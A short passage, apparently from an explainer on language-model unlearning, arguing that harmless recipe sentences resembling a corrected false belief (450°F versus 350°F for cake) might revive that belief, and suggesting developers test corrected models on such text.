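Harmless text might also revive the belief. "Bake the cake at 450°F." and "Bake the cake at 350°F." score 0.96 on Yoon and colleagues' measure of similarity. Ordinary cookbooks contain many sentences in the same form, and many of these correctly give 450°F for pizza or roast potatoes. If the results on unlearned names carry over, these recipes would be more likely to revive the belief than an essay on the history of cakes. A developer could test a corrected model on such recipes before training it on anything else.
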